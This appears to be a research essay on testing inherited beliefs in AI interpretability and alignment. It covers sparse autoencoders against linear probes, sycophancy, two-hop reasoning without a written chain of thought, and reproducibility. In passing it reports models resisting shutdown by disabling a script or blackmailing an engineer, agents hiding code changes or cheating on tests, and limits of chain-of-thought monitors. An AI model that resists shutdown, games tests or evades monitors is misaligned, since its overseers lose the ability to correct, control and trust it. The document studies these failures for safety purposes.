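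The team's published SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than on the model's conversations. To give SAEs a fair chance, the team trained new ones on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Fine-tuning worked about as well as training from scratch, and closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

The choice of task has a weakness, though. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.999, so the best SAEs could realistically do was tie it. They could still have passed, because Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged by an SAE that came close in a different way. But a task on which linear probes struggle would have been more informative.

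The failure is also hard to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed or distorted the concepts that matter. The SAE may also have represented accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case sparsity would not stop a probe from relying on the accidental ones. The team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should generalise better than a linear probe.

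### The same question on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, deliberately looked for tasks that probes would find hard. They collected 113 yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had been on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they did the following:

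1. Train five ordinary kinds of classifier on the model's activations at the last token.
2. Train SAE probes on the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differs most between the two answers.
3. Pick the ordinary classifier with the best validation AUROC and record its AUROC on the test data.
4. Pick again with the SAE probes included, and record how much the test AUROC changes.

This measures what a researcher gains from having SAEs available, and the gain can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. A researcher who has both will pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

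Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that. SAEs were supposed to help in difficult conditions, so the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested eight of the tasks on data of a different kind. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. In one failure, a unit that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The unit responded to the English words but not the French ones, a limitation that its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate.

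Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset when using each unit's strongest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

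In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of the researchers, Subhash and Josh, describe this as a pattern. Promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and they add that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" At one point SAEs seemed to do better on very noisy data because the researchers had chosen the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't tell in advance which method would win.

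The paper also gives evidence on whether reconstruction error is a good measure of progress. It compares eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Over that period, reconstruction at a given sparsity improved, but probing performance improved slightly at most, and the trend was not statistically significant.

A commenter on *Takeaways* objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse in this comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent the relevant concept there. When it doesn't, an ordinary classifier can still combine many weak clues into an answer, but a probe with only a few units can't. One respondent agreed that testing several layers would be fairer, but doubted that it would make a big difference. The respondent also accepted that the results hardly matter to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features.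 The results do count against the hope that SAEs would be useful more broadly.

### Did the belief cost time?

The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority partly because of its own result, which it called disheartening but not a sufficient reason by itself. It also cited Kantamneni and colleagues, the steering results from AxBench, and an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods.

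A hypothetical example shows why several failures persuaded the team when one didn't. Suppose there is an even chance that SAEs are a major advance. Suppose also that they would beat the baseline on 40% of the tasks people try today if they are a major advance, and on 10% if they aren't. One failure lowers the chance that they are a major advance only from 50% to 40%, but four independent failures lower it to about 16%. The four actual failures were not fully independent. At least three came from experiments that relied mainly on Gemma 2 models, so a problem with the SAEs for those models could have contributed to all three.

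The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In its December 2025 retrospective, it wrote that its progress was "much slower than it could have been" if it had used proxy tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. A proxy task is an objective task where success would count as progress towards the real goal. The team felt that it had learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs about whether they would give an interpretable view of any activation, and that the probing test had taught it far more.

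This is the most direct testimony so far that a belief was tested late. The team describes its own work, admits a mistake, and names what it should have done instead. At least a simple version of the test was possible earlier, since linear probes were years old and researchers had published SAEs for language models by October 2023. There is also fair evidence that the belief was common and mostly untested. Smith and colleagues say that much of the field had invested heavily in SAEs, and in early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues found only a handful of studies that tried them on a practical task, most of them limited to one example.

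But this testimony comes from an essay that recommends proxy tasks, and no second team spent 2024 using them for comparison. An early failure on them might have changed little, because people could have blamed it on immature SAEs and carried on. The team says it lost time in finding out what SAEs can do, but there is no direct evidence that spending that time on something else would have made AI safer.

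### Random parts and random networks

To test an SAE on a practical task, researchers need labelled data and must decide which task matters. Two controls that take less work can first show whether the SAE's good scores mean anything.

Korznikov and colleagues propose three baselines that keep the real language model but make part of the SAE random. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values, so training can only determine when each unit is active. The second fixes the encoder's directions at random values, so training can adjust only the thresholds and what each unit contributes to the reconstruction. The third lets the decoder's directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more. All three train on the same data as the normal SAE. If they score nearly as well as it does, the score is poor evidence that training found meaningful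 features.

These results are averages over three training runs of one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active units per token. Probing is the accuracy of the best single unit, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing SAE units can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
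| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

On automatic descriptions, the usual measure of readability, the SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of the 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

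The best-performing baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful feature. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The probing score then fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681, so the main point still holds. Almost any concept will line up with some of the nearly 74,000 units, and such matches raise the standard scores considerably. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

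Each baseline takes about 12 hours on one GPU. The paper recommends training all three alongside any new SAE, using several random seeds where possible, and looking at the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring a pass or fail.

The other control leaves the method alone and makes the language model random. Méloux and colleagues, who named their paper after the dead salmon, turn this into a statistical test. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each, and computes

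$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the score on random copy $b$. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random copy scores as high as the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095 and the finding is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

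They tried the test on probes, not SAEs. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to words like "wonderful". Probes for parts of speech did do significantly better at the middle layers, though by much less than the comparison with guessing had suggested.

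Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. Checking it takes more compute for SAEs than for probes, because each random copy needs its own SAE. At 12 GPU-hours per SAE, 20 copies would take 240 GPU-hours.

Passing both controls would show that an SAE has learned something that comes from the model's training, but not that the SAE is worth using. The team that wants to monitor a coding agent can check this most quickly by running a linear probe and an SAE probe on the same unfamiliar transcripts. If the linear probe scores 0.99, the team doesn't need an SAE to detect cheating.

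### Finding what nobody was looking for

The main defence of SAEs is that these tests used them for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, point out that the large negative results all start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen, such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the successes, researchers used SAEs to find concepts they hadn't chosen in advance, for example to learn which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it, and what a language model represents when it adds numbers. A linear probe can't answer such questions, because the researcher has to choose the concept before training the probe.

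Smith and colleagues had a success of this kind in their own test. One of the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to activate on question marks, and the team then found that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Doing so also helped the linear probe, so the published result slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

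Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. An SAE unit that responded mostly to punctuation could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. Subhash and Josh still thought the SAE was considerably easier to use, and expected the ordinary probe to miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

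Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were known, so the fact that it neatly separates the failures from the successes is weak evidence for it. The direct comparisons are also inconclusive, because the researchers tried the simple method after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. In a fairer test, researchers would plant several flaws in a dataset and give two groups a day to find them, one with an SAE and one without. In work close to this, researchers trained models to pursue a hidden goal, and SAEs helped other researchers find it. The DeepMind team admires that work but notes that the searchers had access to the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so the SAEs may have succeeded partly by serving as a clever text search.

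Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, suggested another use for SAEs in a reply to Smith and colleagues. Researchers sometimes know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, and the two go together in all the available examples. Labelling those examples can't separate them, but a person can read the SAE's units and switch off the ones about gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which makes it a weaker demonstration. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up often if people put as much effort into making data as into interpretability.

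Another reader thought the harmful-intent test was unfair because the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. Even an SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then make some errors when scored against the labels. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse, because its own concept should matter more there. That would be a better test of whether SAEs explain models, though someone who needs to catch harmful requests would still want the linear probe.

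### Whether research should have to be useful early

The DeepMind retrospective recommends proxy tasks for nearly all interpretability research. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would change your mind about being closer to the goal. They warn that people can optimise a proxy until success no longer indicates progress, as with a lie detector that works only when a model writes down that it is about to lie. Understanding can also count as a proxy task if it leads to a prediction that could fail. For open-ended projects, the team suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that the findings help with.

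It also wants researchers to try the simplest method first. In one project, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they needed no interpretability tools.

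Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important science. Ngo argued that curiosity and a wish to find deep truths often drive such work, and that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to, least of all within ten years. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer even tries to solve the whole problem, but said this complaint was mostly aimed at other work.

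One reply was that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another was that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger, so it is not a safe guide on its own. The team had anticipated the objection in its retrospective and partly accepts it. They say they might be giving up some breakthroughs and that part of the field should do curiosity-driven work, but they think interpretability already has too much of it because researchers enjoy it. They also describe the two-week mark as a point to decide consciously whether to continue.

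Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's side, because nobody remembers the open-ended programmes that led nowhere. Ngo's argument about timing is stronger. A method that needs ten more years will often fail an early test of usefulness, so failing is little evidence against its long-term promise. But SAE researchers were already optimising a number that was a bad guide, so they were not choosing between a practical test and pure curiosity. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes something of a middle course, following its curiosity while it explores a model and using objective tasks mainly at the end to check its findings. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful, but thinks most researchers would need more guardrails.

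### SAE research in late 2026

Researchers still work on SAEs, and some new papers take the criticism into account. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) tests the benchmarks themselves on artificial data with known features. It includes three deliberately damaged SAEs and one perfect one, which a reliable benchmark should tell apart. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training goal so that the reconstruction keeps what simple classifiers could read from the original activations. This targets the kind of loss that Smith and colleagues saw on unfamiliar prompts. The paper notes that its method isn't guaranteed to put a labelled concept into a few units, which a sparse probe would need.

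In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored new SAEs on 113 probing tasks, citing Kantamneni and colleagues. Performance on probing tasks is a better target than reconstruction error alone. But SAEs can improve steadily relative to one another while a plain linear probe still outperforms them all, so the comparison still needs to include ordinary classifiers.

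Random baselines are also appearing in papers that aren't mainly about evaluation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains SAEs with random decoders as controls and finds that the normal ones reconstruct each layer better with fewer active features. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies SAEs to a model that predicts the course of diseases and compares them with random directions and a standard statistical method. Its SAE used 18.3 active units on average and the alternatives about 14, and the paper states that the comparison therefore doesn't establish that SAEs are better at equal sparsity.

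## Checking beliefs about what training does

Most of the cases so far concern tools for studying or changing a finished model. Researchers also inherit beliefs about how training shaped a model's behavior, such as the belief that RLHF caused mode collapse in text-davinci-002. These beliefs are harder to check, because developers rarely publish their training data and a proper test may require training several models. Researchers have now retested three such beliefs. Each time, the first result was real but depended on a particular model or dataset.

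### Do large base models flatter the user?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their large base models, which had only learned to predict text, strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's stated view. The preference grew with model size. People often blame feedback training for sycophancy, since human raters may prefer answers that agree with them, but in this study RLHF neither added to the preference nor removed it.

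The researchers' prompts introduced a user with a short biography, then had the user ask whether the assistant agreed with a claim, such as that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. Each prompt ended just before the assistant's choice between "agree" and "disagree", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found the result odd, because such a prompt gives a text predictor no evidence that the assistant shares the user's opinions. When nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models, the base model davinci gave the user's answer an average probability of 49%, and a newer base model, code-davinci-002, gave it 57%. Only some of the fine-tuned models were clearly sycophantic, with text-davinci-002 at 95% and text-davinci-003 at 93%. Reinforcement learning was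 not necessary for sycophancy, since OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning. That kind of fine-tuning did not always produce sycophancy, because text-davinci-001, made with the same family of methods, scored only 60%.

nostalgebraist repeated the test more carefully in 2023, because people kept citing the original finding. Readers then suggested several reasons for the disagreement:

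- **The prompt ended differently.** Anthropic's version added the words "I believe the best answer is". With that ending, davinci's score rose from 53.7% to 56.7%, and a new base model's fell from 53.5% to 52.6%.
- **The score was different.** Perez and colleagues had counted how often the user's answer was the more likely one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Counting gave very similar results.
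- **Anthropic's models were not pure base models.** They might first have learned to imitate a polite assistant. Perez had already said that they had not.

The remaining possible explanation is the models, which two companies had trained on different text. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models pick up sycophancy from online conversations between people with similar views. If so, a model's sycophancy should depend on how many of these conversations its training data includes, but nobody outside the company can check this without access to that data.

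*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in a third model family, in the larger base models of Google's PaLM. Sycophancy grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. This evidence supports the claim that some large base models are sycophantic, but not the general claim.

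### Agreeing with a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues ran their own test on 13 open models, covering four base models and later training stages of each. They used four multiple-choice datasets and showed each question with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". If the model's own answer is C, they calculate

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(C) - \log p_0(B), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s,$$

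where $p_0$ is a probability before the claim and $\text{gap}_s$ is the same difference after it. The answer can change to B only if the push is at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$.

Suppose a base model gives C a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. The gap in log-probability is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.2 towards B changes the answer. After fine-tuning, the same model might give C 0.98 and B 0.01, a gap of about 4.6. A push of 2.4 would then leave C about nine times as likely as B. Counting changed answers would make the fine-tuned model look less sycophantic, even though the claim moved it twice as far. This matters in practice because post-training increased the typical lead of a model's most likely answer by a factor of two to twenty.

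Measured by push, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons on each dataset, the base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. But the effect in base models was modest. A sentence that only mentioned an option moved them about as much as the unreliable stranger did, and the user's own opinion multiplied the odds by a further factor of only about 2.7.

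The results were different when the researchers challenged a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave way more often than its base model, and most dropped more than half of the answers in which they had little confidence. When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question.

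The paper concludes that how often models give up an answer is unrelated to how firmly they hold it. That fits several models when the user names an alternative, but when the user objected without naming one, every post-trained model kept its firmly held answers more often than its loosely held ones.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the earlier disagreement arose because researchers had measured two behaviours under one name. That may be right for the literature as a whole, but it can't explain the disagreement between Perez and nostalgebraist, who used the same questions. The new test also covered facts rather than opinions, and mostly involved models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its results still conflict with others, including Genadi and colleagues' finding that small base models gave way to a bare challenge about half the time.

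Some projects assume that preference training causes sycophancy, so they try to reduce it by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The Tülu 3 models backed down most often when a user objected without giving a reason after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this behavior. In the OLMo 2 models, it increased at every training stage.

### Combining two facts without writing the steps

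Many plans for overseeing AI agents rely on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. These plans look safer if models cannot reason without writing. One inherited belief is that a model cannot combine two separately learned facts without writing out its reasoning.

Real facts make it hard to test whether a model can combine two facts internally. A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have seen that answer in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) therefore uses invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is asked where Russ's spouse was born. If it writes out its reasoning, it can produce "Hay" first and then recall Hay's birthplace, but if it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps internally.

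They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such chains. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the data included only the two separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the combined question. The models could recall the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they performed at chance level. In the two open models, the correct answer was no more likely than an answer taken from a different question.

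The researchers then tried two ways to fix this, and neither helped. A transformer runs its layers in order, so the first fact must be stored in an earlier layer than the second. Random storage would get the order right about half the time, which alone should allow about 50% accuracy. The researchers still forced the right order by training the first kind of fact into the early layers and the second into later ones. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally while reading the question.

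The experiments up to this point gave a well-controlled negative result on models from three developers. But the paper, which the researchers revised in 2025, also reports results from changing how the models got the facts.

| Where the two facts came from | Combined question, no written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
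| Both invented, in the prompt with ten other chains | Above chance |
| First invented, second learned in pretraining | About 20% correct |

The last row is the most informative. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that a person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model could already name Scala's creator, and after training it could sometimes immediately name the creator of Nadia's favourite language. That answer can't have been in its training data, because Nadia doesn't exist. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly. It answered about a third that many.

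Balesni and colleagues don't know why this worked when two invented facts failed. They suspect that the internal representation that makes the model write "Hay" differs from the one it needs to look up Hay's birthplace. A real name like "Scala" may not have this problem, because the model has been trained on it in many contexts, but the experiments don't test that. Unlike the failed set-up, the successful one also taught around 20 facts at a time and included no worked examples of combining them. Preliminary runs showed that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases don't explain the difference in results.

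So the general belief is false, although the narrow result holds. Evidence from real facts supports the same conclusion. When Arora and colleagues suppressed Llama's "Texas" neurons, Llama output the capital of a different state.

The belief is even less safe to rely on in late 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern how much a model can work out silently, not facts like Russ's marriage, and that ability is what matters to a monitoring project. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing it directly by having agents attempt whole tasks while a monitor reads their reasoning.

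### Removing a misbehaviour by training on cases like it

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model acting as an agent learns that someone plans to shut it down and has the means to blackmail an engineer. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. An obvious remedy is to train models on many examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on Claude Sonnet 4. They generated about 10,000 transcripts closely resembling the tests and trained the model only on those in which the assistant did not misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

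They then improved the answers by generating them with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, which they removed before training. The assistant's actions in the transcripts were as good as before, but it now explained its reasons. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A very different dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth of that larger amount. In these conversations a *user* faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice and has nothing to gain. The careful answers mattered here too. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the same training left misbehaviour at 19%.

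| Training material | Before improving the answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Situations like the test | 15% | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice to users | 19% | About 1% |

On these tests, the quality of the answers mattered more than how closely the training material resembled the test. Resemblance did matter on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, where training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour and the advice data gave the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues consider such direct training risky for a broad failure, because the test can no longer detect the problem, most of which remains. They still think it sensible for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to one known jailbreak.

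They add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmails, but in unfamiliar settings it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

Training on material even less like the tests also helped. The researchers trained a base model on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, none written to target blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

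In December 2026 Lindsey, whose team is also at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues reported, because they tried many datasets and recommend the ones that carried over best. Their successes are therefore weak evidence of how training usually generalises. Researchers have kept looking for failures after models passed the old tests. In a later 2026 study, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy.

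Work outside Anthropic's production training further complicates the belief. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the training data that made a version of Google's Gemini blackmail people. They found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples did not stop the blackmail, but having a different model write the answers did. As with Claude, the source and quality of the answers seem to matter more than which situations the data cover.

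In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, by repeatedly trying to improve scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. So a method developed to improve a benchmark score can still work beyond that benchmark. One possible reason these methods did is that the agents optimised several benchmarks at once. The agents could also choose their training data, so the study didn't test training on near-copies of the benchmark.

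The advice to teach a model the reasons for a behaviour, not just the behaviour, could easily become another belief that researchers inherit without testing. The evidence for it comes mostly from small and mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to replicate it. For a team working with a different model, the idea is promising but still needs checking.

### A second model family and a second dataset

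Before planning around a claim about training, a team should repeat the result on both a second model family and a second dataset. The three cases show why one of these isn't enough. Perez and colleagues found the same trend on political questions as on questions about language research, so another dataset would probably have made them more confident, but another company's models did not show the trend. In the two-hop reasoning case, models from three developers failed on the same invented facts, and the ability appeared only with different data. In the blackmail case, the researchers found the problem by testing the same trained model on something else.

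The second model family should have different pretraining from the first. A larger version of the first model may share its training text, and a model fine-tuned from it has the same base. Yao and colleagues, for example, count five lineages, but Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same base model, so the study has four independent starting points. If the project will use only one model, the second family should be the one that model belongs to, even if the claim holds well in other models.

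The second dataset should differ from the first in whatever most plausibly caused the first result. Rewording the questions about Russ would have produced the same failure again. The useful change was to replace one invented fact with a real one. When testing a training method, the second dataset should contain a different kind of misbehaviour from the training examples.

Often the team doesn't have to train anything, because developers of open models such as OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 publish versions from several stages of training. The team can run the same test on each version to see at which stage a behaviour appears. As with steering, the team should first reproduce the original result.

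The team with the coding agent might believe that fine-tuning on honest transcripts, in which the agent reports that a task is impossible instead of editing the tests, will stop it cheating. It could fine-tune its own model and one from another developer, then measure cheating on new coding tasks and on spreadsheet tasks where the agent can invent missing figures. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Coding tasks | Spreadsheet tasks |
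|---|---|---|
| The team's model | 30% → 4% | 28% → 25% |
| The other model | 26% → 5% | 31% → 29% |

The method reduces cheating on coding tasks in both models, but the results don't clearly show that it does so elsewhere. If the second model had still cheated on 24% of coding tasks, the team would have learned that the method's effect depends on the model.

With 100 spreadsheet runs before training and 100 after, a fall from 28% to 25% is compatible with a true change anywhere from a rise of about 9 percentage points to a fall of 15. With 400 of each, the range narrows to between a rise of 3 points and a fall of 9, which rules out a benefit like the one on coding tasks. The team should also repeat the fine-tuning with another random seed, because more test runs can't show how much the result varies between training runs.

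Agreement between two models is still limited evidence. If a finding held in only half of all model families, it would also hold in a randomly chosen second family half the time. A team that will deploy its agent only on coding tasks could accept the result in the table and go ahead. If the agent will also handle spreadsheets, the team needs different training data and a third kind of task for testing the agent.

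## Running checks as a routine, by people and by AI agents

Most of the checks in the earlier cases happened because somebody began to doubt a particular belief. A lab that wants regular checks has to set aside time for them and keep the results where people on the next project will find them.

### One page per belief

The record below is for the team building a monitor for its coding agent. The belief, its source and all the numbers are invented.

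| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A monitor that reads only the last 2,000 tokens of a transcript catches at least 95% of the cheating that a monitor of the whole transcript catches |
| Source | Another team's internal report, March 2026; no other experiment found |
| Conditions tested | One agent, 60 transcripts, most under 5,000 tokens |
| Conditions here | A newer agent, transcripts of about 80,000 tokens |
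| Check | 40 long transcripts in which the full monitor caught cheating; three days; a checker from another project |
| Result | 12 November 2026: the short monitor caught 31 of 40 (78%, 95% interval 62–88%) |
| Decision | Read whole transcripts |
| Retest if | The agent or the monitor's model changes, or transcripts become much shorter; otherwise in November 2027 |

The last row matters because a test result can also become an inherited belief. In two years somebody will remember that "we tried short windows and they don't work", although both the agent and the monitor will have changed since the test. A date alone is a poor trigger for retesting, because a new model can be released a month after the test.

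### Making time and finding a checker

The team could reserve six of its 126 working days for the tests with the highest expected net value before it plans anything else. That covers the three-day transcript test and the one-day test of raters, and leaves two days to investigate an alarm. Without a reserve, someone has to argue for each test separately, often when the project is already late.

Someone from another project should run the test, because the project's own team has reasons to hope for a particular answer. An outsider knows less about the set-up, though, so the test may fail for reasons unrelated to the belief being tested. The team should therefore comment on the plan before there are any results, since objections raised only after an unwelcome result are less credible.

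Null results also need to be published somewhere. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made reproducibility an official track in 2026, and its *MLRC 2026* invites papers that confirm, partly replicate or fail to reproduce earlier results. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) had proposed a similar track, arguing that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them. A three-day test is usually too small for a paper, but the lab can still publish its record of the test.

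### 2,226 papers in 19 days

The closest thing to such a routine on a large scale was a public challenge in summer 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the website AlphaXiv asked volunteers to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another large conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* asked for a public logbook with one page per claim, which an automated judge then checked. It offered 20 dollars of GPU credit to the first 750 applicants and welcomed repeat attempts at the same paper.

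Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and participants reproduced 266 papers in full. In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the mistake was in the paper.

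*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mentions two safeguards in the challenge. The organisers told the judge not to trust the agents' own assessments and rechecked every claim that an agent said it had falsified.

### What a failed reproduction by an agent means

Salunkhe and colleagues also tested how well AI agents reproduce papers. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, picked one result from each to reproduce, and set a tolerance and a computing budget. Four AI models each tried every paper once. The best success rate was 41% when the paper came with code, data and trained weights, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

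Runs cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

These rates probably understate what agents could do in late 2026, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Older benchmarks don't settle whether they do. PaperBench requires agents to replicate papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21% on it in early 2025, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results. Recent models get nearly everything right on an easier benchmark, where the released code is known to work.

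At these success rates, an agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and an agent reproduces true claims 41% of the time and appears to reproduce false ones 2% of the time. A success raises the claim's probability to about 99%, while a failure lowers it only to 71%. If the agent has to write the code and reproduces true claims 15% of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 80% to 78%.

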